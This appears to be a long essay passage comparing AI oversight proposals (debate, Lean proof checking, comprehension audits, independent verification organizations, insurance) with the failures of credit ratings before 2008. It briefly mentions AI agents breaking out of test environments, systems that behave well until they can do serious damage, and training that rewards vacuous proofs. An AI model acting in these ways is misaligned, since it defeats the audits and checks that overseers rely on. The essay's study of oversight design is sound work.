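An opponent needs access to the material behind an artifact, and the judge needs to know that the opponent's evidence is genuine. An opponent who sees only a safety report can look for contradictions in it, but cannot discover that the researchers left out a failed experiment. Developers could give opponents the raw results, code and logs, and let them quote from records that neither side can alter. The judge could then check a quotation against the records instead of deciding whom to trust.

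The opponent's reward should also depend on whether it is right. Suppose 10 of 100 artifacts are flawed, and the opponent finds the flaw in 8 of them but invents an objection to each of the 90 sound ones. If the judge accepts 90 percent of the valid objections and 10 percent of the invented ones, it rejects about 7 flawed artifacts and 9 sound ones, so more than half of its rejections are mistakes. Letting the opponent agree that an artifact is sound, and penalising false objections, would reduce these mistakes. But a judge still has to decide which objections are false, and any errors it makes will carry over into the opponent's rewards.

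The judge is therefore the hardest part to replace. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a large code change that narrows to whether the live system uses a particular version of a library. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. A debate about an ABS CDO could similarly have narrowed to the question of how often its BBB bonds would default together, and a judge could have asked for the calculation that some agency specialists made in 2006. But a judge could not have looked up the answer to the next question, which was how likely house prices were to fall nationwide.

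Debate could still have helped by showing how much depended on that question. If a bank's case for AAA had rested on house prices alone, the protocol from Li and colleagues would not have rejected it as fragile. An argument that depends on a single claim has a ρ of 1, because Bob always knows which part to check. But the debate would have focused on house prices, and a judge who could not settle that question could have refused the bank's answer. The bank would then have had to offer a thicker cushion or accept a lower rating. A developer whose safety case depends entirely on one untestable belief about its model would similarly have to find evidence that does not rely on that belief or make a weaker claim.

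## Machine-checked proofs and tests of human understanding

A debate ends with a person deciding some small question. In mathematics, a computer program can check every step of an argument instead, so people can know that a result is right without understanding why. Comprehension audits, by contrast, test whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it, and pause the work if they do not.

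### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first defines a whole number *n* as even if *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. They then state that if *m* and *n* are even, so is *m* + *n*. The proof uses whole numbers *a* and *b* such that *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b* to show that *m* + *n* is twice *a* + *b*. A small program called the kernel checks that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*) follows from Lean's basic rules or from theorems it has already checked.

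The kernel only checks proofs, so it can be much simpler than the AI systems that search for them. It applies the same rules to a proof of five steps as to one of five million, and it rejects any proof with an invalid step. People have to trust the kernel, the computer that runs it and a few axioms, or basic assumptions. They can guard against a fault in the kernel by also checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel.

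In Pollanen's formula, the share of unsound candidates that a proof checker approves is close to zero. Its approval is therefore reliable even if most of the proofs it receives are wrong, and submitting a false proof repeatedly does not get it approved.

But the kernel does not check whether a statement means what its author intended. If the definition had allowed *k* to be a fraction, every whole number would count as even, and the kernel would accept a proof that 3 is even. It will also accept a proof that every prime number divisible by 4 is larger than a million. Mathematicians call this statement vacuous because it is true only because there are no such primes.

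### The matrix multiplication exponent

Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices (tables of numbers) the usual way takes about *n*³ operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of *n* that any method can approach as *n* grows. Decades of work had shown that it is at most about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to be 2. In November 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that it is exactly 9/4.

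*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) compares the 111-page paper with the part that OpenAI formalised in Lean. The formal statement covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, counting each operation as one unit. It puts the exponent at 9/4 over every field, meaning any number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

The paper's theorem is broader than the Lean proof in two ways. It covers methods that use division, and it shows that for each *n*, multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 256 when *n* is 16. Leaving out division makes little difference to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that methods over infinite fields can do without it.

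Go Check Yourself, a website that audits such results, rebuilt the Lean proof and ran two separately written kernels on it, both of which accepted it (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). The proof and the OpenAI files it depends on have 257,771 lines, but the file that contains the statement is short enough for a person to read.

The paper also contained an important result that nobody at OpenAI had noticed, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*. While deriving the exponent, the model had proved a minimum size for certain networks that test whether all the items in a list are different. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, pointed out that this implies a minimum size for ordinary logic circuits too, which grows faster than the length of the list. They described this as overcoming a long-standing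 barrier.

OpenAI had explained the step from networks to circuits only in prose, so Go Check Yourself proved it in Lean. It also constructed a circuit that solves the problem for each list size in the theorem. Otherwise, the claim that every circuit for the task must be large might have been true simply because no such circuit existed.

### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any smooth four-dimensional space with the same basic shape as a sphere can also be matched to the sphere smoothly, with no sharp corners in either direction. One counterexample is enough to disprove it.

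OpenAI released six papers, which follow two routes. The first uses tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to develop. The second uses objects called monopoles and is the only one with a Lean proof. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) jokes that the first route may be nonsense and adds, "That's how late 2026 mathematics works, isn't it?" Morrison has started a project to formalise that route.

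A public build of the Lean proof succeeded using only Lean's standard axioms and no skipped steps, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The theorem establishes that the conjecture is false but does not cover the papers' other results, such as the existence of infinitely many of these unusual spheres.

*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) explains that OpenAI adapted the formal statement from one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. That leaves less room for a convenient definition, but a reader still has to compare the statement with the usual conjecture, because Lean's kernel does not. The usual version concerns compact spaces, roughly those of finite extent, and the formal version omits this condition. The omission is harmless because a four-dimensional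 space that is not compact cannot have the same basic shape as the sphere, but the reader has to know this to see that the two versions agree.

Comparing a formal statement with its intended meaning still takes far less work than checking the proof. For an earlier OpenAI release of ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader has twelve formal statements to compare, rather than 249 pages to check. Formal checking also catches mistakes. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three unformalised papers in October 2026 after somebody found a sign error.

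### Correct calculations with wrong inputs

A rating calculation could pass a proof checker and still mislead investors. A Lean proof could confirm the earlier calculation that losses had a 1.2 percent chance of reaching a senior tranche, but it could not confirm that real borrowers had a 5 percent chance of default.

When Moody's rated CPDOs, a coding error meant that its program did not calculate what the model required, so an attempt to prove that the code matched the model would have failed. S&P's rating of the Rembrandt CPDO notes used a volatility that was far too low, but a proof checker would have found nothing wrong with the calculation. Inputs were also the main reason that ABS CDO ratings failed.

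AI developers can state some useful properties of a program exactly, such as that it never reads files outside one folder. A proof of this property would cover every possible input, which no number of tests can do. But a precise requirement can be incomplete. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The company also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

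If developers reward AI systems for accepted proofs, training could favour shortcuts like this. TauCetiProject, which formalises mathematics in Lean, has an AI reviewer whose instructions include looking for vacuous statements and statements that do not match the intended mathematics.

Honesty and harmlessness are much harder to define than sorting. A developer could prove that a filter blocks every output a classifier labels as harmful, but the classifier might label the wrong outputs. The code that runs a model also does not describe how the model will behave. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), who call this behaviour "an emergent property" that people cannot yet read from the code and parameters. A proof could confirm the arithmetic in an overall safety assessment, but not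 the probability that a shared assumption is false.

### Examining the people

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people who approve AI-assisted work. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least three quarters of the companies' new code. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They expect the volume of AI output to exceed what reviewers have time to check long before experts become unable to understand it.

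In a comprehension audit, independent experts working inside an AI developer choose contributions to examine, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They pick some at random and others because the work is important or shows signs of careless review. They study the code and records before telling the team about the audit, then call a meeting at short notice that lasts perhaps ninety minutes.

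The meeting resembles a doctoral oral examination. Team members may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. The auditors look for evidence that team members understood the work when they approved it, so learning about it afterwards does not count. The required depth of understanding depends on the subject.

| Required depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
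| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour, which nobody has to explain beyond what the field knows |

At least one team member must be able to answer each important question. If the team fails, the developer pauses the release, including internal release, of every system that depends on the work until the auditors confirm that the team now understands what it had missed. After repeated failures, the developer suspends the unit's permission to release anything and withdraws the affected releases. Individuals face no penalty, which gives them less reason to hide what they do not know.

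If teams fail to understand a quarter of their contributions, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand 5 percent, 17 audits have only a 58 percent chance, and 90 are needed for a 99 percent chance. A modest number of audits can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding but will usually miss a single dangerous contribution.

No developer has yet tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the developer's staff about 150. They acknowledge that finding no problems could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits did not measure understanding. A developer could help settle this by having the auditors also examine people who had not done the work but had spent a day studying an AI summary of it. If those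 people passed, the audits would be too easy.

### Larger changes, fewer comments

To find out whether human review was already declining, Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared January to March 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. The data include 54,000 to 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose by 183 percent.

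The table leaves out 42 accounts that submitted unusually large numbers of changes. The comment rates come directly from the study, and the other figures come from its monthly totals.

| | January–March 2024 | June 2026, no AI use detected | June 2026, AI use detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that another person reviewed | 77.4% | 78.8% | 71.2% |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
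| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, but comments per change fell by only about a quarter. Much of the decline in comments per line therefore came from changes getting larger. This is still worrying if larger changes need more scrutiny. However, the line counts include generated or copied files, which may need little review, and AI tools may be fixing problems before a person sees the code.

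Human review fell more sharply for the 42 high-volume accounts, from about 49 percent of their changes in early 2024 to 20 percent in June 2026. But in projects that were active throughout the study, the June 2026 figure was 44 percent, so most of the fall came from a shift in which projects the data covered. Public projects may also differ from the private code of leading AI companies, and a comment is only a rough sign of attention.

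Using AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. AI use impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, with no significant gain in efficiency on average. The effect may be smaller for experts working on familiar code, but experts also have to learn new tools.

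### A video for every paper

Theoretical computer scientists have begun to require evidence that authors understand their papers. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in the field, say in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools have made it much easier for authors to solve important open problems in papers they don't understand. They worry that speakers will be unable to answer basic questions. For the 2027 conference, they limited each author to five papers and made submissions public under the authors' names.

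STOC's *Author Video Instructions* also require a video of 20 to 30 minutes for every paper, in which a human author appears and explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. AI may help prepare the slides but is not allowed to give the talk. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

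The public list from STOC contains 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. At 25 minutes per paper, watching every video once would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 members of the programme committee. This is far less work than examining every author in person.

It is also a weaker test, because an author can rehearse and nobody asks follow-up questions. Bodkin and colleagues use a fictional audit to show why such questions matter. A team leader gives a good account of a system that ranks experiments and says it leaves out unfinished ones. When the auditor asks to see where this happens in the code, the team finds that the system fills in the missing scores with the median of the finished experiments. An unfinished experiment could therefore have come first, and nobody on the team knows whether one did.

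A proof checker can supply the evidence of correctness that a clear explanation does not, so the two tests work well together in mathematics. The circuit result that OpenAI overlooked also shows that understanding a proof is useful even when its correctness is not in doubt.

### Would an audit have stopped the ABS CDO ratings?

An auditor at Moody's in 2006 would probably have found failures quickly, given how little Kolchinsky's staff knew about mortgage bonds. Pausing ratings until the staff could explain them would have forced Moody's to train people, hire more or rate fewer deals.

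But the agencies could also have learned to pass without changing any AAA ratings. Because different people may answer different questions, an ABS specialist could have explained the mortgage ratings and a CDO specialist could have explained the copula. Both could have explained their half of the method well without noticing that the two halves together counted the benefit of diversification twice.

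The audits do cover how the parts of a system work together, so a good auditor might have asked why S&P put the correlation between two subprime bonds at only 0.3. An analyst could have replied that this matched the figure for two companies in the same industry and was well above what past mortgage losses suggested. That would have been an informed answer by the standards of the time.

Bodkin and colleagues let informed but mistaken people pass. In another of their fictional cases, a benchmark score shifts by six points, so an engineer runs the test again, gets a normal result and reports only that one. The engineer cannot justify leaving out the first result but knows what happened and can discuss the flaw, so the team passes with a recommendation to be more rigorous. Bodkin and colleagues argue that a test of understanding gives a clearer signal if it does not also punish errors of judgment.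 A developer therefore needs a separate check on whether the analysis is right.

Some of the best-informed people in the rating business would easily have passed a test of understanding. Stein could explain why the mortgage data were inadequate, and the members of Moody's CPDO committee understood the coding error but left the ratings in place.

For ABS CDOs, the written record of an audit might have been more useful than the grade. In March 2007, Fitch's staff could say how small a fall in house prices would break their model. If an auditor had asked them this in 2004 and published the answer, investors could have judged for themselves whether such a fall was unlikely enough for a AAA rating. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that developers could publish redacted audit reports. To be useful in this way, those reports would have to include the conditions under which the team expects its conclusions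 to fail.

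## Independent auditors: reforms after 2008 and current plans for AI

An auditor who discovers how a conclusion could fail may still hesitate to report it, especially if the audited company can hire someone else next year. After 2008, lawmakers tried to reduce this pressure on rating agencies. Governments and AI companies are now setting up independent audits of AI, and under most of their plans the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

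### How honest raters can produce inflated ratings

The issuer-pays system can inflate ratings even if every agency gives its honest opinion. Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) models a seller who can obtain several ratings and publish only the best one.

Suppose a security deserves a score of 70. Two raters assess it independently, and each is equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 points too low. Both are right on average. But if the seller publishes only the higher score, buyers see 72 three times out of four and 68 the rest of the time, for an average of 71. If the security is so complicated that the raters are off by 10 points, the average published score is 75.

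| Size of each rater's error | One rater | Better of two | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 70 | 71 | 71.5 |
| 10 points | 70 | 75 | 77.5 |

Sellers therefore gain most from shopping when their products are hard to assess, and more competition among raters makes the inflation worse.

A buyer who knows that the seller consulted two raters can discount the rating. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models a market in which some buyers take ratings at face value. Agencies can also inflate a rating deliberately, at some risk to their reputation. They do so more readily when more buyers are trusting, and during booms, when a bad security is less likely to fail and expose them. Suppose an inflated rating earns an extra $1 million in fees, while exposure would cost $20 million in future business. Inflating the rating is profitable if the chance of exposure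 is 2 percent, which makes the expected cost $400,000, but not if the chance is 10 percent, which makes it $2 million.

Selective publication explains only part of what went wrong with CDOs. In 2006 and 2007, S&P and Moody's each rated at least 85 percent of them, so at least 70 percent carried both ratings, and the seller had hidden neither. A bank could still play the agencies against each other before the ratings were final. Both agencies also assumed too little correlation between subprime bonds. When two raters make the same mistake, a seller gains nothing by choosing between them, and a buyer who sees both ratings gets no warning.

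### What the reforms changed

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the crisis, became law in 2010. It told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, created an office at the SEC to examine the rating agencies every year, and exposed them to more lawsuits. The SEC had adopted a separate rule in 2009 to address ratings shopping. When a bank hires an agency to rate a structured product, it must make the same information available to rival agencies so they can publish their own ratings. But nobody pays the rivals for this work, and a harsh rating may offend a future client.

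The European Union went further in 2013. Issuers of structured products must now hire two agencies, and issuers of products built from other securitisations generally have to change agencies after four years. Investors can also sue an agency for intentional or grossly negligent misconduct.

Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, argues that the American reforms failed. Financial institutions still relied on ratings mechanically, and many regulations still referred to them. The SEC's yearly examinations found numerous failures, many in mortgage-related ratings, but the SEC imposed little discipline. It also did not name the agency responsible for each failure, so an agency could fail an examination without losing any customers.

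Partnoy explains the agencies' survival with an argument he has made since 1999. If a rule lets an insurer buy only highly rated bonds, issuers will pay for a high rating even if it contains no information, because the rating gives them a licence to sell to that insurer. On this view, a bad record hurts an agency little as long as the rules still require its ratings.

Statistical studies disagree about whether ratings improved. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that after the law passed, agencies gave companies lower ratings and issued more false warnings, meaning junk ratings for companies that did not default within a year. It also found that investors reacted less to downgrades. These results look more like self-protection by the agencies than better analysis. But *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2017) found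 that company ratings became better at predicting default after the crisis, while investors relied on them less. If so, both changes were what reformers wanted.

Both studies cover ordinary company debt, but the ratings that had failed were those of structured products, where the evidence is less encouraging. In 2015 S&P paid more than $58 million to settle SEC charges over its ratings of commercial mortgage bonds. The SEC said that in 2011, a year after Dodd-Frank, S&P had used a more lenient method than the one it described to investors.

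According to Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* (2026), the issuer-pays model and the dominance of a few large rating agencies are essentially unchanged, and international bank capital rules still use some ratings.

The *Credit rating agencies multi-firm review* (2026), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers a sample of agencies and describes the risk of conflicts of interest as inherent in their business model. The FCA expects agencies to review old ratings with controls at least as strong as those for new ones, and to promptly report any error in a method, even if no rating changes. Either requirement would have caught serious failings before 2008, when S&P did not rerun old subprime ratings through its new model and Moody's kept quiet about its CPDO coding error. But the review mostly restates what the FCA expects, and its concrete findings concern how agencies treat environmental,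 social and governance factors. It also names no agency, which was one of Partnoy's complaints about the SEC.

### How much did the auditor see?

AAA ratings did not show how much evidence supported them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that AI audits state this, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the developer's word and examine the whole company, including systems it uses only internally.

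AAL-1 matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of leading systems. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require auditors to have more access to confidential material and rely less on the company's statements. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

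These levels describe confidence in the audit, not the safety of the system. An AAL-2 audit that finds serious problems is more informative than an AAL-1 audit that finds none, but a customer could easily mistake the higher level for a better safety grade.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A rating agency that followed this rule in 2007 would have had to withdraw many ratings as soon as house prices stopped rising. They are less definite about payment. They recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts to prevent developers from shopping for lenient auditors. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.

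Evaluators' access has improved since they wrote, though on the developers' terms. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that disagreements over publishing the findings have already begun. An evaluator inside the company can see much more than an outsider, but may find it harder to criticise people who work with it every day and can end the arrangement.

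### Laws passed and proposed

Several American laws and bills rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check whether AI developers meet safety goals. The table shows where these laws and bills stood in October 2026, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Status | Who must have an audit | Who approves the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
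| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | No designated body |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; pilot programme | Nobody | Consumer protection department, up to five IVOs |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | Nobody | Government Operations Agency |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House of Representatives | Largest frontier developers, every six months | Department of Commerce |

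Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires audits. The auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of the developers. The effect of this requirement will depend largely on how courts and officials interpret that phrase, since a firm that owns no shares in a developer may still rely on it for future fees.

Connecticut's pilot is voluntary, but a company that passes can use the result as evidence in its defence if someone sues. The certificate therefore has value even if it is weak evidence of safety, much like the licence Partnoy describes. He warned policymakers that reliance on private evaluators is hard to undo once it is written into law.

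California's governor signed two laws on September 9. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for recognising IVOs. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing audits needed for compliance with state law. A software trade association objected that California was setting up its own regime before national and international standards were ready. OpenAI supported both laws.

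The FRONTIER Act would have the widest reach. Its duties for developers increase with their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports it too, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But in mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that no AI bill approved by a House committee had reached a vote of the full House. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

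Its six-month assessment schedule would also lag behind model releases. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months. At that rate, a developer would release roughly three models between assessments. An assessment could still test whether a company manages risk well, but some models would be in wide use before any IVO had examined them.

### Paying into a common fund

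Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers no longer choose or directly pay their evaluators. Developers would instead have to pay fees into a common fund, scaled to the work their systems require. A fund administrator, which neither developers nor IVOs would help govern, would choose an IVO for each evaluation. IVOs would compete by submitting plans stating the question, the methods and the evidence they needed. A developer could object to an IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

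The administrator would pay the IVO for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the IVO found. It would not pay extra for finding more problems, because that would bias the IVO toward finding them. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the developers nor the original IVO could block that spending. An IVO could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer could not pass by withholding information.

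In the example of the 70-point security, assigning one rater at random removes the inflation, because the average published score is 70 however large the errors are, but it does not make that rater more accurate. If the administrator assigned two raters and published both scores, errors of 10 points would put the scores 20 points apart half the time, and buyers would see that the security was hard to assess.

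Assignment works less well if the administrator cannot tell good evaluators from bad ones. Suppose an IVO approves 50 systems a year without examining any, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster within the year. The IVO still has a 95 percent chance of having no disasters that year. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want an oversight body to inspect a sample of each IVO's work, and suggest slipping test cases with known answers into the IVO's normal workload. These checks are probably the most important part of the plan, because disasters are too rare to reveal a careless evaluator.

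The precedents for these plans support them less than they appear to. American companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but the board supervises auditors, and each company still pays its own auditor directly. Drug companies' fees support reviews by a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration, rather than by private firms. The closest match is the power of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to order an independent review of a financial firm at the firm's expense. The authority may choose the reviewer.

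In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new structured product, but the final Dodd-Frank Act only told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. Nobody therefore knows whether assignment would have produced better ratings. Most of the institutions that Kalkar and colleagues describe do not exist yet, and some of the authors run evaluation projects that could benefit from such a fund. Their plan addresses who pays, but a well-paid, randomly assigned IVO could still share a mistaken assumption with every other IVO. They acknowledge a version of this risk, noting that many current evaluators and developers' staff move in the same social circles and think alike about AI.

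### Insurers with their own money at risk

Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes replacing the paid auditor with an insurer. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would pay when their systems harmed other people. Because the insurer would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the customer if it charged too much, it would have a reason to hire good evaluators, monitor the developer throughout the year and demand improvements as a condition of cover.

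Weil's model is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to test vehicles. Insurers want accurate tests because they pay for the accidents. Under Weil's proposal, the government would set the minimum insurance coverage and check that insurers could meet their obligations, but would not have to judge which AI systems were safe. Weil argues that a government able to regulate a market of independent verification organizations (IVOs) well would have little need for them.

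The credit crisis is an awkward precedent, because some of the worst judges of CDOs had their own money at risk. AIG, then one of the world's largest insurers, sold protection on almost $80 billion of CDO tranches. In August 2007 the head of the unit responsible told investors he could not reasonably imagine losing a dollar on these contracts. As the CDOs fell in value, AIG had to hand over more and more cash as collateral, and in September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion to keep it out of bankruptcy. Banks that had kept senior tranches also lost heavily.

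Ambac and MBIA made the same mistake as AIG, and Ambac filed for bankruptcy in 2010. Weil, who insists on adequate capital, could reply that AIG sold its protection through swaps, outside the rules that require insurers to hold reserves. That reply does not apply to Ambac and MBIA, which were state-supervised insurers whose whole business was guaranteeing bonds.

An insurer that covers a rare risk gets little feedback on whether its price is right. Suppose it charges 0.1 percent a year for a risk that has a 1 percent annual chance of a total loss. Over five years it has a 95 percent chance of paying no claims, so the business looks profitable. Its managers collect their bonuses, and a competitor that charges the correct price loses customers to it. As Weil says, underpricing eventually costs the insurer money, but perhaps only after it has driven more careful insurers out of the market.

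By contrast, the specialist buyers of BBB mortgage bonds, who expected frequent losses, had checked the loans closely because carelessness soon cost them money. This supports Weil's view of losses that occur often enough for insurers to learn from them, such as those from data breaches or faulty financial advice.

He concedes that an insurer cannot pay for an extreme catastrophe, so the possibility of one hardly affects the premium, and the insurer has no more at stake on such risks than a paid auditor. He notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than private insurers could cover. For these risks he wants continued public oversight, disclosure of insurers' risk assessments, and an arrangement like the one for American nuclear reactors, in which every operator contributes after an accident at any reactor. He also suggests that courts award punitive damages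 after near misses.

Weil expects insurance to reduce extreme risks indirectly, because better containment and closer monitoring prevent both small and large harms. This is plausible for an AI agent that often breaks out of its test environment, but less so for a system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious damage. Such a system would produce no small claims, just as a senior tranche loses nothing in an average economy.

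### Making auditors pay for mistakes

Lawmakers could make auditors liable for what they approve instead of replacing them. Partnoy and others have argued that financial gatekeepers should face strict liability, with some limits. A gatekeeper would then owe damages when something it approved caused harm, even if it had been careful.

Langenbucher opposes this for AI. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but experts still disagree about what "fairness" or "explainability" means in an AI system. Neither an auditor nor its insurer could therefore predict what a court would decide, and auditors would protect themselves by demanding excessive precautions. AI auditors also usually examine one question, such as bias, with limited access to the system, while the public may assume that they have checked everything. The developer can often prevent the harm more cheaply than the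 auditor can.

Damages could also be out of proportion to the fee. An auditor that charged $2 million and faced a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion judgment would have an expected liability of $10 million, so it would have to raise its price at least fivefold or refuse the work.

Rating agencies did refuse to let issuers use their ratings when Dodd-Frank threatened them with a milder form of liability. The law removed an exemption that had protected them from lawsuits over ratings quoted in the offering documents for bonds. In July 2010, the agencies forbade issuers to quote their ratings. SEC rules required the offering documents for many asset-backed bonds to include ratings, so new sales stalled. Within days, the SEC allowed issuers to leave the ratings out, and it later made this permission indefinite. Partnoy calls this an end-run around Congress. It also shows how much bargaining power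 evaluators have once a market cannot operate without them.

Even liability for carelessness can be unpredictable. Langenbucher describes PIP, a French company that made breast implants from industrial silicone. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP without making surprise inspections or checking its purchase records, steps that could have exposed the fraud. German courts found that TÜV had met its obligations, while French courts held it liable for the same conduct. European rules now require surprise inspections.

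In the United States, the June 2026 discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. An IVO that copied a developer's failure rate without checking it might therefore not have been liable, whereas S&P was liable under an ordinary duty of care for a similar lapse over the Rembrandt notes.

Langenbucher would rely mainly on accreditation, disclosure and rules on independence. Evaluators would publish their testing methods and standards, along with short certificates for individual systems. These disclosures could also make an ordinary duty of care easier to apply, because a court could compare what an auditor did with what other auditors normally do. If all auditors used the same inadequate test, however, the comparison would make each of them look careful.
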